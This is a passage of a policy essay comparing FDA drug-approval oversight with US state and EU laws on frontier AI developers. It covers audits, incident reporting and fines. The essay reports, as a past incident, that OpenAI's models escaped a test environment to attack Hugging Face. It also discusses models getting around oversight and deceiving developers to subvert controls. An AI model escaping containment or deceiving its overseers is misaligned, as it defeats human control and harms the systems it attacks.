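In June 2025 the FDA introduced priority vouchers for drugs that support "national interests." It promises to review these drugs in one or two months instead of six to ten, according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *Hazards Ahead for FDA's Drug Review Process* (2026). Newsday reports that senior officials, rather than staff reviewers, vote on the drugs. PBS reports that agency leaders were unsure who had the legal authority to sign the approvals.

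CSPI (2026), a consumer advocacy group, found that 10 of the first 22 drugs to receive vouchers came from companies that had made pricing deals with the White House. Large companies may be more likely both to make such deals and to have promising drugs, so this doesn't prove favouritism. But favouritism is hard to rule out when the people who choose the drugs can also outvote the scientists.

Political appointees can also block a product that the scientists support. BioCentury's *Memo details Høeg's role in blocking Tzield approval* (2026) describes how Tracy Beth Høeg, then acting head of the FDA's drug centre, repeatedly overruled career staff to stop an approval of Tzield, a diabetes drug. She did not document the evidence for her decisions, and the details came out because her successor, Michael Davis, wrote a memo. A rule requiring officials to publish reasons for AI purchasing decisions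 should therefore cover refusals as well as approvals. Otherwise, an official could use it to create difficulties only for suppliers that staff distrusted.

Congress had trouble getting information too. In February 2026 Rep. Auchincloss's office (2026) complained that the FDA had not answered two earlier letters about the vouchers. By contrast, the law specifically requires DOT&E's director to comply with Congress's requests for information about testing.

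The FDA also had more than 1,000 open jobs in November 2026, after a mass departure of staff the year before (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*). Its power to keep drugs off the market survived all this. Its scientists' role was easier to change because it rested largely on custom. A law on AI approvals would need to name the official who makes the finding and require anyone who overrules it to sign separately.

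### Laws that apply whether or not the government buys

A purchasing office may hesitate to refuse a product that its own agency wants. Three states and the European Union now have regulatory powers over frontier developers that don't depend on buying their products.

The newest state law is Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The governor signed it in July 2026 even though the Trump administration strongly opposed state regulation of AI developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that the act's audit requirement has no equivalent in California or New York. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) sets out the duties in those two states, and The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026) describes the European powers.

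| Law | Main duties or powers | Outside check on the developer | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Published safety framework, whistleblower protection and incident reports within 15 days, since January 2026 | No required audit | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Published safety framework and incident reports within 72 hours, from January 2027 | No required audit | $1 million for a first violation |
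| Illinois's act | Incident reports within 72 hours from January 2027; published safety framework from January 2028 | Yearly independent audit from January 2028 | $1 million for a first violation, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission can restrict a general-purpose model's access to the market, since August 2026 | The Commission can evaluate the model | 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

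Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* observes that the state laws reach any developer whose models are accessible to their residents, which in practice means every major one. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) therefore calls them "a de facto national compliance standard." A developer would have to give up its customers in three large states to avoid these laws, so making a separate version for the government would not exempt it.

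State laws also cover models that a company has never sold. In Illinois, a large developer's safety framework must address the risk that a model will get around oversight during internal use. No federal purchasing rule applied to the test environment from which OpenAI's models escaped to attack Hugging Face.

Illinois's auditors will check whether a developer follows the law and its own framework. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift from documenting safety processes to demonstrating that they work. But the developer writes the framework and sets its risk thresholds, so it could pass the audit with weak thresholds. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor. The act forbids payment that depends on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. A harsh auditor could still lose the next year's contract,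 as a FedRAMP assessor could.

The Illinois framework only has to cover extreme risks, in which a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The harm from an assistant wrongly agreeing with a benefits caseworker falls far below that level. Even an attack like the one on Hugging Face, if it injured nobody and caused less than $1 billion in damage, would have to be reported only if the models had deceived their developer to subvert its controls and had materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

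The fines are also small for the largest companies. OpenAI currently takes in about $50 billion a year, or $1 million roughly every 11 minutes. A European fine of 3% of annual revenue would be about $1.5 billion. The European Commission can also test a model itself and keep it off the market, which makes its powers the closest of the four to the FDA's. But the EU's act doesn't apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

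Britain's AI Security Institute has expert testers, but it is not a regulator and does not decide what government departments buy.

The Illinois act also has a gap for government use, because its definition of catastrophic risk excludes the "lawful activity of the federal government." If the Pentagon used a model lawfully but recklessly, the developer's framework would not have to address the danger, and the state's auditor would have nothing to check on that point.
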